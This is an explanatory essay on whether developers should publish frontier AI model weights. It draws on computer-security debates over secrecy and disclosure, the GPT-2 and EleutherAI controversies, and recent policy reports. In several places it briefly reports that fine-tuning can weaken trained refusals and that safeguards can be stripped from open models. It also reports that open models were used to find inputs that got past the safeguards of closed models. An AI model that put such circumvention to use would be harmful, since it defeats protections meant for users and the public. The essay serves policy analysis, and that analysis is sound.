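# Releasing powerful AI models to outside scientists for safety evaluation, and the security-through-obscurity argument

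## Ways of sharing an AI model, and what computer security learned about secrecy

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Scientists test these models to find out what they can do, how they fail, and whether someone could use them to cause serious harm. Much of this testing takes place inside the companies. Outside scientists can usually reach a frontier model only through the developer's servers, on terms the developer sets.

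People disagree about how much more access outsiders should have. Some researchers want developers to publish their most capable models so that anyone can examine them. Some of these researchers call closed models "security through obscurity", the computer security term for protecting a system mainly by keeping how it works secret. Opponents answer that publication also gives the model to people who would misuse it, and that nobody can take it back. A third group wants developers to give vetted scientists deep access but keep the model themselves. This section explains what a developer hands over in each case and where the distrust of obscurity comes from.

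### What a developer can share

A language model is stored as a set of files containing numbers called weights. When someone types a question, a program cuts the text into small pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a long series of layers. The basic step inside a layer is y = f(Wx + b), where x is the input list, W and b are weights, f is a simple fixed function, and y is the list passed to the next step. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The program picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

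Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples so that the model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and decline certain requests. No programmer writes the weights by hand, and people can learn almost nothing about the model just by reading the numbers in its files.

The files are small considering the effort it takes to produce them. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who obtains a copy can skip the training and needs only enough hardware to run the model.

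Most users of a frontier model never receive these files. They have API (application programming interface) access, which means they send text to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and get an answer back. The developer can log every request, limit how many a customer makes, screen both the requests and the answers, and close accounts. It can also change the model or withdraw it.

Someone who holds the weights can run the model without anyone monitoring its use or being able to cut off access. The developer's filters don't apply either, because they are separate programs that run on its servers and do not come with the weights. The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on examples they choose, to add a skill or weaken its trained refusals. Some developers also offer fine-tuning through an API, but they can see the examples and reject them.

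Much of what interests scientists lies inside the model. With the weights, they can record the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a text, and change them to see how the answer changes. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input or weight changed slightly, and use them to search for inputs that make the model misbehave. And they can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, even if the developer has retired it.

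Researchers describe the depth of access in terms of a box. Black-box access shows only outputs. Grey-box access shows some of the internals, and white-box access lets a person see and alter everything inside the model. The full range looks like this:

| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | What outsiders can alter | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside access | Only what the developer reports | Nothing | The developer |
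| API access (normally black-box) | Outputs | Their own inputs, and sometimes the model itself through supervised fine-tuning | The developer |
| Grey-box access | Outputs and some internals, such as probabilities or selected activations | Whatever the developer permits | The developer |
| White-box access on the developer's machines | Everything inside the model | Everything, within a controlled setting | The developer |
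| Open-weight release | Everything inside the model | Everything, in a private copy | Anyone who downloads them |

The last column matters as much as the others because white-box access and open-weight release offer the same view of the model's internals, but white-box access leaves the files where they are, while open-weight release makes them available to the whole world. Structured access is the general name for controlled use that allows study without handing over the weights. Proposals of this kind divide the range of access more finely, into numbered levels. An open-weight release may not include the training data and code, and without them outsiders can experiment on the finished model but cannot reconstruct how the developer made it.

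Access can also differ within a single row of the table. A developer may give an outside evaluator (a scientist or organisation that tests a model and does not work for its developer) API access to a version of the model without filters or refusals. This is still black-box access, but it allows quite different tests from those an ordinary customer could run.

One of several things evaluators want to establish is a model's capability, meaning the most it can do when someone tries hard to get the best out of it. The evaluator sets tasks with checkable answers, supplies tools, allows several attempts and counts the successes. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because better instructions or a little fine-tuning might have brought the ability out. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Dangerous-capability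 evaluations use the same method to test for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Because a refusal can hide an ability, evaluators prefer to run these tests on a version of the model that does not refuse.

An evaluator studying a model's tendencies wants to know what it does without being told to, for instance whether it misleads its user or goes beyond its instructions when a task runs into trouble. This requires testing the model in many varied situations and estimating how often the behaviour occurs. Rare behaviour is hard to catch. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 conversations, an evaluator who samples 1,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

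Evaluators also test safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. The evaluator acts as an attacker and records how much time and skill it takes to get forbidden help. A weak model may do little damage even if its safeguards are weak, but the safety of a strong model depends heavily on them, so neither a safeguard test nor a capability test can replace the other.

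### Secret designs and secret keys

Computer security took its distrust of secrecy from military codes. In early 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who taught German at HEC Paris, published a two-part article on military cryptography. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages armies needed to protect, and an enemy could capture codebooks on the battlefield. Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a field cipher. Several are about convenience, such as being portable and easy enough for soldiers to operate under stress. The second, the one that lasted, is that a cipher must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands.

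The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this in 1949 to "the enemy knows the system". According to a former official cited by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, a US government security centre routinely assumed that serial number 1 of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

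The principle depends on distinguishing a system's design from its key. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, gives a toy example in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). A cipher replaces the letters of the alphabet with consecutive numbers. That rule is the design, and the number that stands for A is the key. An enemy who knows the design needs at most 26 guesses, so the cipher is worthless once the rule gets out. Modern systems leave the rule public and make the key long. A key of 128 binary digits has 2^128 possible values, roughly 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine trying a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

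The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten gives two reasons for keeping a key secret rather than a design in his post *Security by Obscurity*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. First, people can easily use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage, whereas varying a design is hard. Second, when a computer picks the keys at random, anyone can work out how much effort an attacker faces, as in the calculation above. No comparable calculation exists for how long an attacker will take to guess a design.

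Programmers sum this up as "no security through obscurity," and they can point to many secret designs that failed. The GSM mobile phone standard relied on secret ciphers, which outsiders broke. In 2023, researchers also broke ciphers that had been kept secret for decades in TETRA, a radio standard that many police forces use. But secret designs that stay secure leave little public record, so a list of failures cannot show how often secrecy fails.

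The US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises that a system's security should not depend on keeping its implementation secret, but this does not rule out secrecy as an additional protection. Governments often keep the ciphers for their classified messages secret, even though those ciphers may well be strong enough to remain secure if published. An enemy then has to discover the design and still needs the key to read the messages.

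Obscurity is a system's only protection if an attacker who learns the secret faces no other defense. If other defenses remain, obscurity is one layer among several, and the delay it adds can be useful. In practice, an owner may trust those other defenses without having tested them. Secrecy makes this more likely because it keeps away the people who would have found the flaws.

### Many eyes, and what to do with a flaw once found

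In 1851 the locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs showed the public how to pick the best locks of the day. When some people worried that he was teaching burglars, he replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". Hobbs was making half of the case for openness, that attackers already have the knowledge. The open-source movement, whose programmers publish their source code for others to read and improve, added that openness helps defenders. Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote about the making of the Linux operating system in the late 1990s, argued in the best-known version of this claim that if enough people read a program's code, somebody will find each bug and somebody will see how to fix it.

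Such help is appealing because, as *What is open security?* points out, an attacker needs only one or a few weaknesses, while a defender must deal with a large number of them in big, complex systems. The paper reasons from the success of Linux, the Apache web server and the Firefox browser that open methods could help with security too. That hope is plausible, but it doesn't rest on a measurement. Cryptography offers firmer support. Swire notes that the inventors of RSA, a standard internet encryption method, made its algorithm entirely public, and that cryptographers trust it because it has withstood years of determined attack.

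Publication lets outsiders look for flaws, but it doesn't ensure that anyone with the necessary expertise will. In 2014 researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in an encryption library that a large part of the web relied on. The flawed code had been public for about two years.

The demand for openness was also narrower than the slogan suggests. In a 2004 critique on Full Disclosure, a mailing list for security specialists, Barry Fitzgerald wrote that free-software advocates ask for disclosure only of programs that people receive. Under the GNU General Public License, the movement's central legal document, programmers who write a program and never distribute it don't have to show anyone the code. Fitzgerald concluded that soldiers and open-source programmers differ less over secrecy than their slogans imply. His full critique appears below Swire's *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*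 (2004).

A harder choice comes when someone finds a flaw in a program that millions of people already run. The finder can tell everyone at once, which an LSE blog post calls full or immediate disclosure. The post says this lets users know they need to protect themselves, but also reveals the flaw to attackers who had not yet discovered it. Under coordinated disclosure, which many practitioners call responsible disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and the public later, after there has been time for a fix. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) observes that security researchers generally do publish the flaws they find, at least after warning a vendor who can repair the software.

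Sometimes an intermediary handles the report of a software flaw. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* describes two kinds. A Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, traditionally checks the reported flaw and then issues a public advisory. Commercial rivals such as iDefense pay the finder and share the information with their clients.

Disclosing a flaw can help attackers even if the vendor waits until a fix is ready. *Network Security*, an economic study of software vendors' choices, notes that an update protects only the customers who install it, while the announcement makes it easier for hackers to reverse-engineer the flaw. A vendor cannot avoid this by informing only its friends. Swire argues that if millions of people have to install a patch, the news will reach attackers too.

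*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws revealed through full disclosure with attacks on flaws revealed through limited disclosure. With full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population, and the risk of a first attack after the report was higher. These findings favour telling the maker first. The long-run argument for full disclosure is that vendors rush products to market with too little testing, and that public embarrassment gives them a reason to test more. The study cannot settle that argument because it covers only attacks on known flaws, not the flaws that vendors avoided by being careful.

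### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Programmers said that secrecy gives no security, but soldiers in the Second World War said that it saves lives, with the slogan "loose lips sink ships". Swire examined this contradiction in a 2004 law review article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. When he announced the article on the Full Disclosure mailing list, in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), he wrote that both clichés are often wrong.

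His model has two variables. The first is how much disclosure helps attackers by revealing a weakness they would not otherwise have seen. The second is how much it helps defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness or alerting more of them to it. Rating each variable as low or high produces four cases.

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
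| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public Domain | Open Source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military/Intelligence | Information Sharing |

In the Open Source case, disclosure is clearly right, because many outsiders use the system, its maker cannot reach only the friendly ones, and nobody has the authority to order a repair everywhere. In the Military case, secrecy is right. A commander knows who the defenders are and can order them to strengthen a position, so publishing the location of a minefield would help the enemy a great deal without telling the army anything new.

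Public Domain covers information that is already so widespread, such as a street map, that disclosing it again changes little for attackers or defenders. Information Sharing is a harder case. If two police forces each hold half the facts about a planned attack, pooling them could stop it, but every additional recipient is another possible leak. Publishing everything and sharing nothing both seem like poor choices here, so the main task is deciding whom to tell.

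Swire argues that so much of computing falls under Open Source because attackers in computing can usually try again. His 2001 draft uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but badly against the second, who may have heard the crash, and worse still once somebody has posted its location on the internet. How long the trick lasts depends on how often attackers come, how much they learn each time, and how easily they share what they learn. A high, thick wall doesn't have this problem because it doesn't rely on surprise.

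Attacks on computers take little effort, and the attacker is seldom hurt. Swire cites a US military report of more than 10,000 attacks on its systems every month. For packaged software, he imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of them rigged to freeze it permanently. Someone with one copy and one try has an 11 in 12 chance of failure. Someone with more copies will ruin at most eleven before finding the way that works, and can then tell everyone else. He adds that video game players already do this for fun, posting a new game's secrets online almost as soon as it comes out.

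The same reasoning shows when secrecy remains useful. If a defender fills in the old pits and digs new ones between attacks, even an enemy who knew where every old pit was has no more useful knowledge than on the first attack. A hidden camera can stay secret longer than a pit because an intruder can walk past it many times without learning that it is there.

Swire also doubted that the programmers' slogan holds throughout computing. The slogan assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, that it leads to better defences, and that those defences spread to others who need them. Swire argued that in practice one or more of these assumptions often fails. Replying to his critics on the mailing list, he said his paper was about how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises beyond ciphers. He agreed that passwords and keys should stay secret in any case.

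Some security specialists found the argument weak. Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, objected to the example of the self-freezing program, arguing that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary and would never need a second copy. Aitel's *Security & Obscurity* (2004) preserves Swire's answer that an attacker sometimes cannot keep trying, for instance when the software runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it. On this view, secrecy can still be useful for software, depending a good deal on whose machine it runs on.

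Adam Shostack, who writes on computer security, liked Swire's paper but raised a practical problem in *Swire on Disclosure*. The paper's model includes a term for how much an attacker learns from each attack, which defenders can rarely estimate. A defender who guesses too low will keep relying on a secret that attackers have already learned. Swire conceded that the estimate is often hard to make.

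Shostack also questioned how Swire had stated the open-source position. Swire compared it to the strongest form of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all information, public or private. Attackers would likewise already know everything that a disclosure could tell them. Shostack thought the position needed only the weaker claim that attackers already know enough. Swire replied that, to the extent that this is true, there is less reason to withhold information. Both versions depend on how well informed the underground is. Hobbs had simply asserted that it was well informed, but Shostack pointed out that this is hard for outsiders to judge.

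Swire's 2006 article, as summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the security motive for secrecy from the competitive motive. A company may keep its design secret because publication would help attackers or because it would help rivals, and the two considerations are largely independent. Swire's 2001 draft predicted that firms with monopoly power would hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies would do the same because they face no market pressure. When an owner cites security as a reason for secrecy, the claim therefore needs checking against the effects of disclosure on attackers and defenders, because the secrecy may be protecting a trade secret.

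Felten thought that Swire's discussion was worthwhile but slightly missed the point of the slogan. According to Princeton CITP, he explained that cryptographers have never opposed secrecy as such, but are careful about which secrets they rely on. The military sometimes has no choice but to break Kerckhoffs's principle. It can't encrypt a troopship and transmit it like a message, so the ship's safety depends on a secret route, which Felten counts as part of the design. But a route also resembles a key, since a navy can choose a new one for every crossing, and the discovery of one need not endanger the next. Swire's defender gains the same advantage by digging fresh pits. The two accounts are more compatible than Felten's criticism suggests. Swire explains when repeated attacks will expose a secret, and Felten explains why it is wise to rely on secrets that can be replaced.

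## The case for publishing the weights

In February 2019 the San Francisco company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a short passage for a page or more, though this usually took a few tries and the text sometimes contained mistakes such as a fire burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam. Because of these risks, OpenAI published a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

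OpenAI admitted that other groups had the skill to copy GPT-2. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what such systems might do. Most current arguments for publishing weights date from the dispute that followed.

### The dispute over GPT-2

Some AI researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold its full model was a smart precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (August 2019). EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) objected to the term "responsible disclosure" because no vendor could fix the problem and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the full model. EFF also complained that a few journalists could try the full model while academics could not. It asked OpenAI to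 give academic researchers full access at the very least, and feared that other private laboratories would feel free to publish less.

Other critics took their arguments from computer security. In mid-2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that researchers could study the threat. *Why We Released Grover*, an article in The Gradient by Rowan Zellers, a PhD student on the team, gave three reasons for sharing the model. Training the largest version cost only $35,000, so a serious propagandist could train a bigger one. Existing models wrote too poorly, and needed too much human help, to do significant damage. Finally, the best generator of fake news also made the best detector. After fine-tuning, Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97 per cent accuracy, and it detected GPT-2's articles with 96 per cent accuracy without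 training on them.

In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Zellers also argued that security through obscurity doesn't work, but his team released its own models cautiously. It published the smaller models at once, but at first gave the largest only to research teams that applied, more than 30 of them, after checking who they were. Several months later it opened that model to everyone. Zellers found the checking slow and disliked that his team had made up the rules alone. He also doubted that it would be enough to let researchers probe a model without seeing its weights, because this would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research on defences.

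In September 2019, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-2. Richard Socher, the company's chief scientist, had first criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* accepted that people could misuse CTRL, but argued that this was why researchers needed it, just as security researchers need access to the tools they defend against. Unlike Socher's argument, which fails once a model becomes dangerous, this one could apply to a model of any strength, but only if studying the model leads to a defence that works.

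Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, set out to show that the delay was futile. A day after OpenAI's announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had estimated that ten rented servers could train a copy of GPT-2 in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues also valued their computing at about $50,000. Neither student had worked on language models before. They rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, adapted Grover's code, and published the weights of a model that predicted most of the test texts about as well as OpenAI's did.

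The students' success shows that two capable newcomers could copy GPT-2 within months, using Grover's published code and computing that Google provided. A spammer could have used the same code but would have had to pay for the computing. The students also reasoned that their release did little harm because so many others could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument, since every group can point to the next one, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The students' dataset remained useful long after the dispute. People were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

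Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained his own copy of the model and would publish it on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as deliberate defiance of OpenAI. Leahy talked with OpenAI's staff for an hour and wasn't convinced, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed his mind. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he kept most of his views about GPT-2 itself, but now thought that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model and that researchers should get into the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. He gave up little by holding back, because his copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had released.

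OpenAI published GPT-2 in steps, an approach it called staged release. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between steps, it gave the unreleased versions to outside partners. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also reported a Cornell study in which 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would.

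When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not know of every threat. It noted that larger models had come out since August and that motivated people could build their own without a release. The critics seem to have been right that publishing GPT-2 would do little harm. But GPT-2 was not good enough to be of much use to criminals, so its release is weak evidence of what would happen with a model they could use.

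It also gave only modest support to the idea that publication leads to defences. OpenAI released a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose that 1 article in 100 is machine-written and that a detector misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 written by people. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

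### EleutherAI's argument

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, and offered it only through an API. That July a group of volunteers, mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, began working on a public version. They called themselves EleutherAI and organised their work on Discord, a chat service. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, recall that the group wanted to make sure the dangers of such models did not stay "hidden behind closed doors".

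Leahy was one of the founders. In 2021 he explained the group's reasons in a post for EleutherAI called *Why Release a Large Language Model?* The argument has five steps:

1. Some important safety research needs the weights of a large model. Researchers cannot study a model's internals without them, and some abilities appear only in large models.
2. Models of GPT-3's size are not dangerous enough to end the world. GPT-3 already existed, and no such disaster had happened.
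3. More than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build.
4. The most dangerous people will get the technology anyway. A few bad actors probably do nearly all the harm, and anyone with enough money can build a model like this.
5. Withholding the weights therefore fails to stop those people and only hampers research on defences. As the post puts it, "Security through obscurity is not security."

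The post also accuses large companies of security theatre, arguing that they can easily put a model behind a paid API and claim to have made the world safer while troll farms and the algorithms that spread disinformation carry on as before. It compares language models to Photoshop. People learned to live with faked photographs, and nobody banned the program or stopped researchers from studying how it could be used to deceive.

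The first premise doesn't depend on the year. If anything, it matters more as models become more capable. But it supports giving researchers the weights, which a developer could do without publishing them. The post's reason for publishing them is that researchers with little money should be able to do this work too.

The second premise is about the models of 2021. A year of GPT-3 without disaster was decent evidence that a model of that size would not run out of control. It was weaker evidence about misuse, because OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own servers and could turn customers away. According to the post, EleutherAI would not release a vastly larger model, "say one quadrillion parameters" (weights), because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3. The post doesn't say where between those two sizes a developer should stop publishing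 weights, and the number of weights is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

The third premise also comes from a time when developers still published their methods. The GPT-3 paper showed everyone that a known design would keep improving as it got bigger. A developer that announces a new model today without explaining how the model was trained reveals much less, so publishing the weights would add more. The figure of 99 per cent is a judgement, since nobody had measured the damage from either the paper or the model.

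As for the fourth premise, the post cites an OpenAI estimate that its lead over anyone copying its work was at most about six months, and names several similar models that others had already built. Most of those came from large technology companies, however, so they are weak evidence of what a criminal group could do. The post also claims that if volunteers could build such a model with donated computing, almost anyone could. But EleutherAI's biggest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in 2022 with 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. *Publication decisions for large language models*, a set of case studies, found that openly published models comparable to GPT-3 arrived more than two years after GPT-3 became public knowledge. Most people therefore had to wait longer for such a model than well-funded companies did.

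That gap matters because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, published weights most benefit people who could use a model but couldn't afford to train one. The post can disregard this group only by assuming that the people who would do the most harm can pay for their own training. That may be true of governments running disinformation campaigns, but it is less obvious for a small group that wants help with a single attack.

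The conclusion is therefore strongest when the first four premises all hold, as they may have for GPT-3. The post's case depends more on its claims about who can build a model and how much harm they could do with it than on whether withholding weights is the kind of obscurity that cryptographers warn against.

### Leahy's later policy

Leahy later became more cautious about publication. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that would not publish its models by default but might make exceptions case by case. Conjecture worried about infohazards, which are pieces of information that could do harm if they spread. In particular, its safety researchers might accidentally discover insights that would help others build more capable AI sooner. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* requires staff to mark every project as secret, private or public. Selected individuals may see a secret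 project, and selected groups may see a private one. Staff may share a public project with anyone but should use discretion.

This was only a partial reversal. Leahy still defended EleutherAI's releases, arguing that most of the danger came from people knowing that large language models were possible. He also said that EleutherAI had always weighed each publication and never had a rule of releasing everything. But the default was now secrecy, so staff would have to think about each piece of research before it got out, while they could still hold it back.

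EleutherAI was founded to make models public, but even it did not think that everything should be public. Phang and colleagues write that the group thinks seriously about releasing its major models, but can't check every conversation in the same way when it does its research in public, so it relies on its members' judgement for those.

### Hidden dangers

Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, made the case to the US Senate in late 2023, when Senator Chuck Schumer invited researchers and companies to a series of meetings on AI. One section of her statement, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, is headed "Closed Models are not Safe: Their Dangers are Just Hidden". She argued that the filters on popular commercial models do more to make them look safe than to make them safe, and that people can get around them very easily. She also said that companies regularly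 suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models' limits. She did not want the public to depend on audits that the companies had approved.

Her complaint about filters is a good reason to distrust a company's assurances, but a weaker reason to publish the weights, because someone who downloads a model doesn't have to get past the company's filters. Her stronger point is about who gets to check for problems, because if a company can close a critic's account, the public cannot know which problems that critic would have found.

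Biderman also wanted developers to release more than the weights. She described papers that reported different scores for the same model on the same test, and argued that other scientists can resolve such disagreements only if they can see the test code, the training data and the experimental set-up. Access to the training data also lets researchers check whether a model is producing something new or repeating text from that data, which they mostly can't do with the weights alone.

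Biderman gave an example of what science loses when companies keep models private. In 2022 Google built Minerva, a mathematics model, but did not let mathematicians use it. Academics who worked with Google on a second model based on Minerva lost access to it when the project ended. EleutherAI began reproducing Minerva, and Biderman said that when she mentioned this at a workshop, a dozen academics came up to thank her. The loss to mathematics was real, but a maths model is an easy case for release because few people would worry about its misuse.

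### Openness as the default

By 2025 supporters of open release had begun to worry that companies would publish their second-best models and keep the best to themselves. OpenAI had published an open-weight model, GPT-OSS, but it was weaker than GPT-5, which the company released two days later and kept closed. Meta, long the best-known publisher of large open models, had delayed its biggest one and suggested that it might not publish its most advanced future models. Brooks (2025) described this pattern in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, used to run public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image models.

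Brooks wants the law to allow powerful open models by default. He thinks a government should restrict one only if the risk is unacceptable and there is no less burdensome way to reduce it. He grants that a developer gives up its controls when it publishes a model, and that these controls measurably reduce some risks in closed models. But he argues that others can also prevent harm. Banks can block payments, social media companies can remove content, security firms can fix software, and companies that sell fertiliser or synthetic DNA can check who is buying.

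Brooks also questions how much confidence anyone should have in estimates of catastrophic risk. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts writes for governments, found wide disagreement about loss of control and no clear answer on whether AI helps cyber attackers more than defenders. Brooks thinks evidence this uncertain cannot justify restrictions, especially if they would leave everyone renting essential technology from a few companies, which he calls "digital feudalism".

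Several 2026 publications describe the benefits he has in mind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, publishing the weights lets more people study a model, test it for weaknesses and improve it, including people who could never afford to train one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that open models spread power more widely and reduce dependence on any single provider. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out that testers can attack an open model with the same tools a real attacker would use, and that other scientists can repeat the tests to check the developer's claims. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open models and so has a stake in whether publishing weights is seen as beneficial.

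Tse and colleagues write that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and skill, and conclude that misuse of these models is mostly a concern with well-resourced attackers. The same obstacle limits the pool of evaluators, because it keeps out many of the academics and small organisations that open release is meant to help. Publishing the weights helps them more if someone also pays for the computers, which is why Biderman spent much of her statement asking the Senate for public funding.

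Publishing the weights also lets anyone with suitable hardware use and adapt a model, but it does less to spread the ability to build one. Brooks counts more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, but he admits that only a few rich companies may be able to build frontier models, and that they may stop sharing them when it no longer suits their business. People who rely on open models would still depend on those companies for new ones.

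None of the three 2026 publications adopts Brooks's default. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement without the condition about capability, although their framework covers near-frontier models, where that condition matters most. They do say that the benefits cannot settle whether a developer should publish a particular model. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that publishing some models could make serious misuse possible, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

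*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Nvidia, Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as favouring open weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic as favouring closed frontier models. The division is only approximate, since Meta hesitated over open weights in 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-OSS. Brooks's position is close to that of a 2024 US government review which, according to the paper, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor and respond to the risks as models improved.

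The main difficulty with his default is that there may be little evidence of danger until after release, when it may be too late to take the model back. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that judgement has to be made again for each new generation, and he also says that a frontier model's risks may be new and unfamiliar. As a partial answer, he would, if necessary, require developers of frontier models to have outsiders test them before release, to share the results with government institutes in the US and UK, and to explain in writing why they decided to publish. The tests could then stop a release if they found a serious danger, but not if they were inconclusive.

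*Beyond the Binary* (2026) would instead put the burden of proof on the developer. It proposes several tiers of openness, and a model's tier would depend on how safe the developer has shown it to be and on the risks of the setting where people will use it. A developer would have to wait to publish a model whose risks nobody yet understands, whereas Brooks's rule would let it publish.

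## The case for withholding the weights

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but publication can't be undone. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining difficulty of open-weight models, and most arguments for withholding weights start from it.

Elizabeth Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, set out the argument at length with Dreksler and other colleagues in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), though her co-authors did not necessarily all endorse every claim. They accepted that publication had so far done more good than harm in ordinary software and most of AI. But they expected some models that match or outperform people across a broad range of mental tasks to be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that point, and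 they left room for publishing riskier models once safety methods and society's defences had improved. In 2019 Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, though he wanted some non-profit institutions to get the model under contract.

### Misuse and deployment risk

Publishing a model could lead to harm in two ways. Misuse is deliberate harm by someone who downloads the model. Deployment risk is the harm that could result when many people run a capable model without containing or monitoring it, even if none of them intends harm. If a law could keep criminals from downloading models, it would reduce misuse but barely affect deployment risk.

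Misuse is a worry partly because running a model is far cheaper than training one. Meta reported using about 1.72 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 2 model, which had 70 billion weights. At $1 to $2 an hour, Seger and colleagues estimated that this cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million. Running the finished model took two rented chips, which together cost about $4 an hour, so the lower estimate would have paid for 49 years of use. Some kinds of misuse may also need only a few answers from the model. For example, someone who wants to disrupt critical infrastructure may need to find only one serious vulnerability.

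By 2025 open models had come close to closed ones in at least one sensitive field. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested its larger GPT-OSS model before release on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risks. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models of either kind came within five points of the estimate for human experts. But other developers' open models did about as well, which limits how much OpenAI's release added.

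The largest models require skill and hardware that limit who can misuse them, but Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team could remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download. The need for expertise would then protect the public only until someone with that expertise shared the result, although the cost of hardware would still keep some people out. Publishing a model's weights can also make closed models less secure. Seger and colleagues describe research in which scientists used open models to find inputs that also got past the safeguards of GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard.

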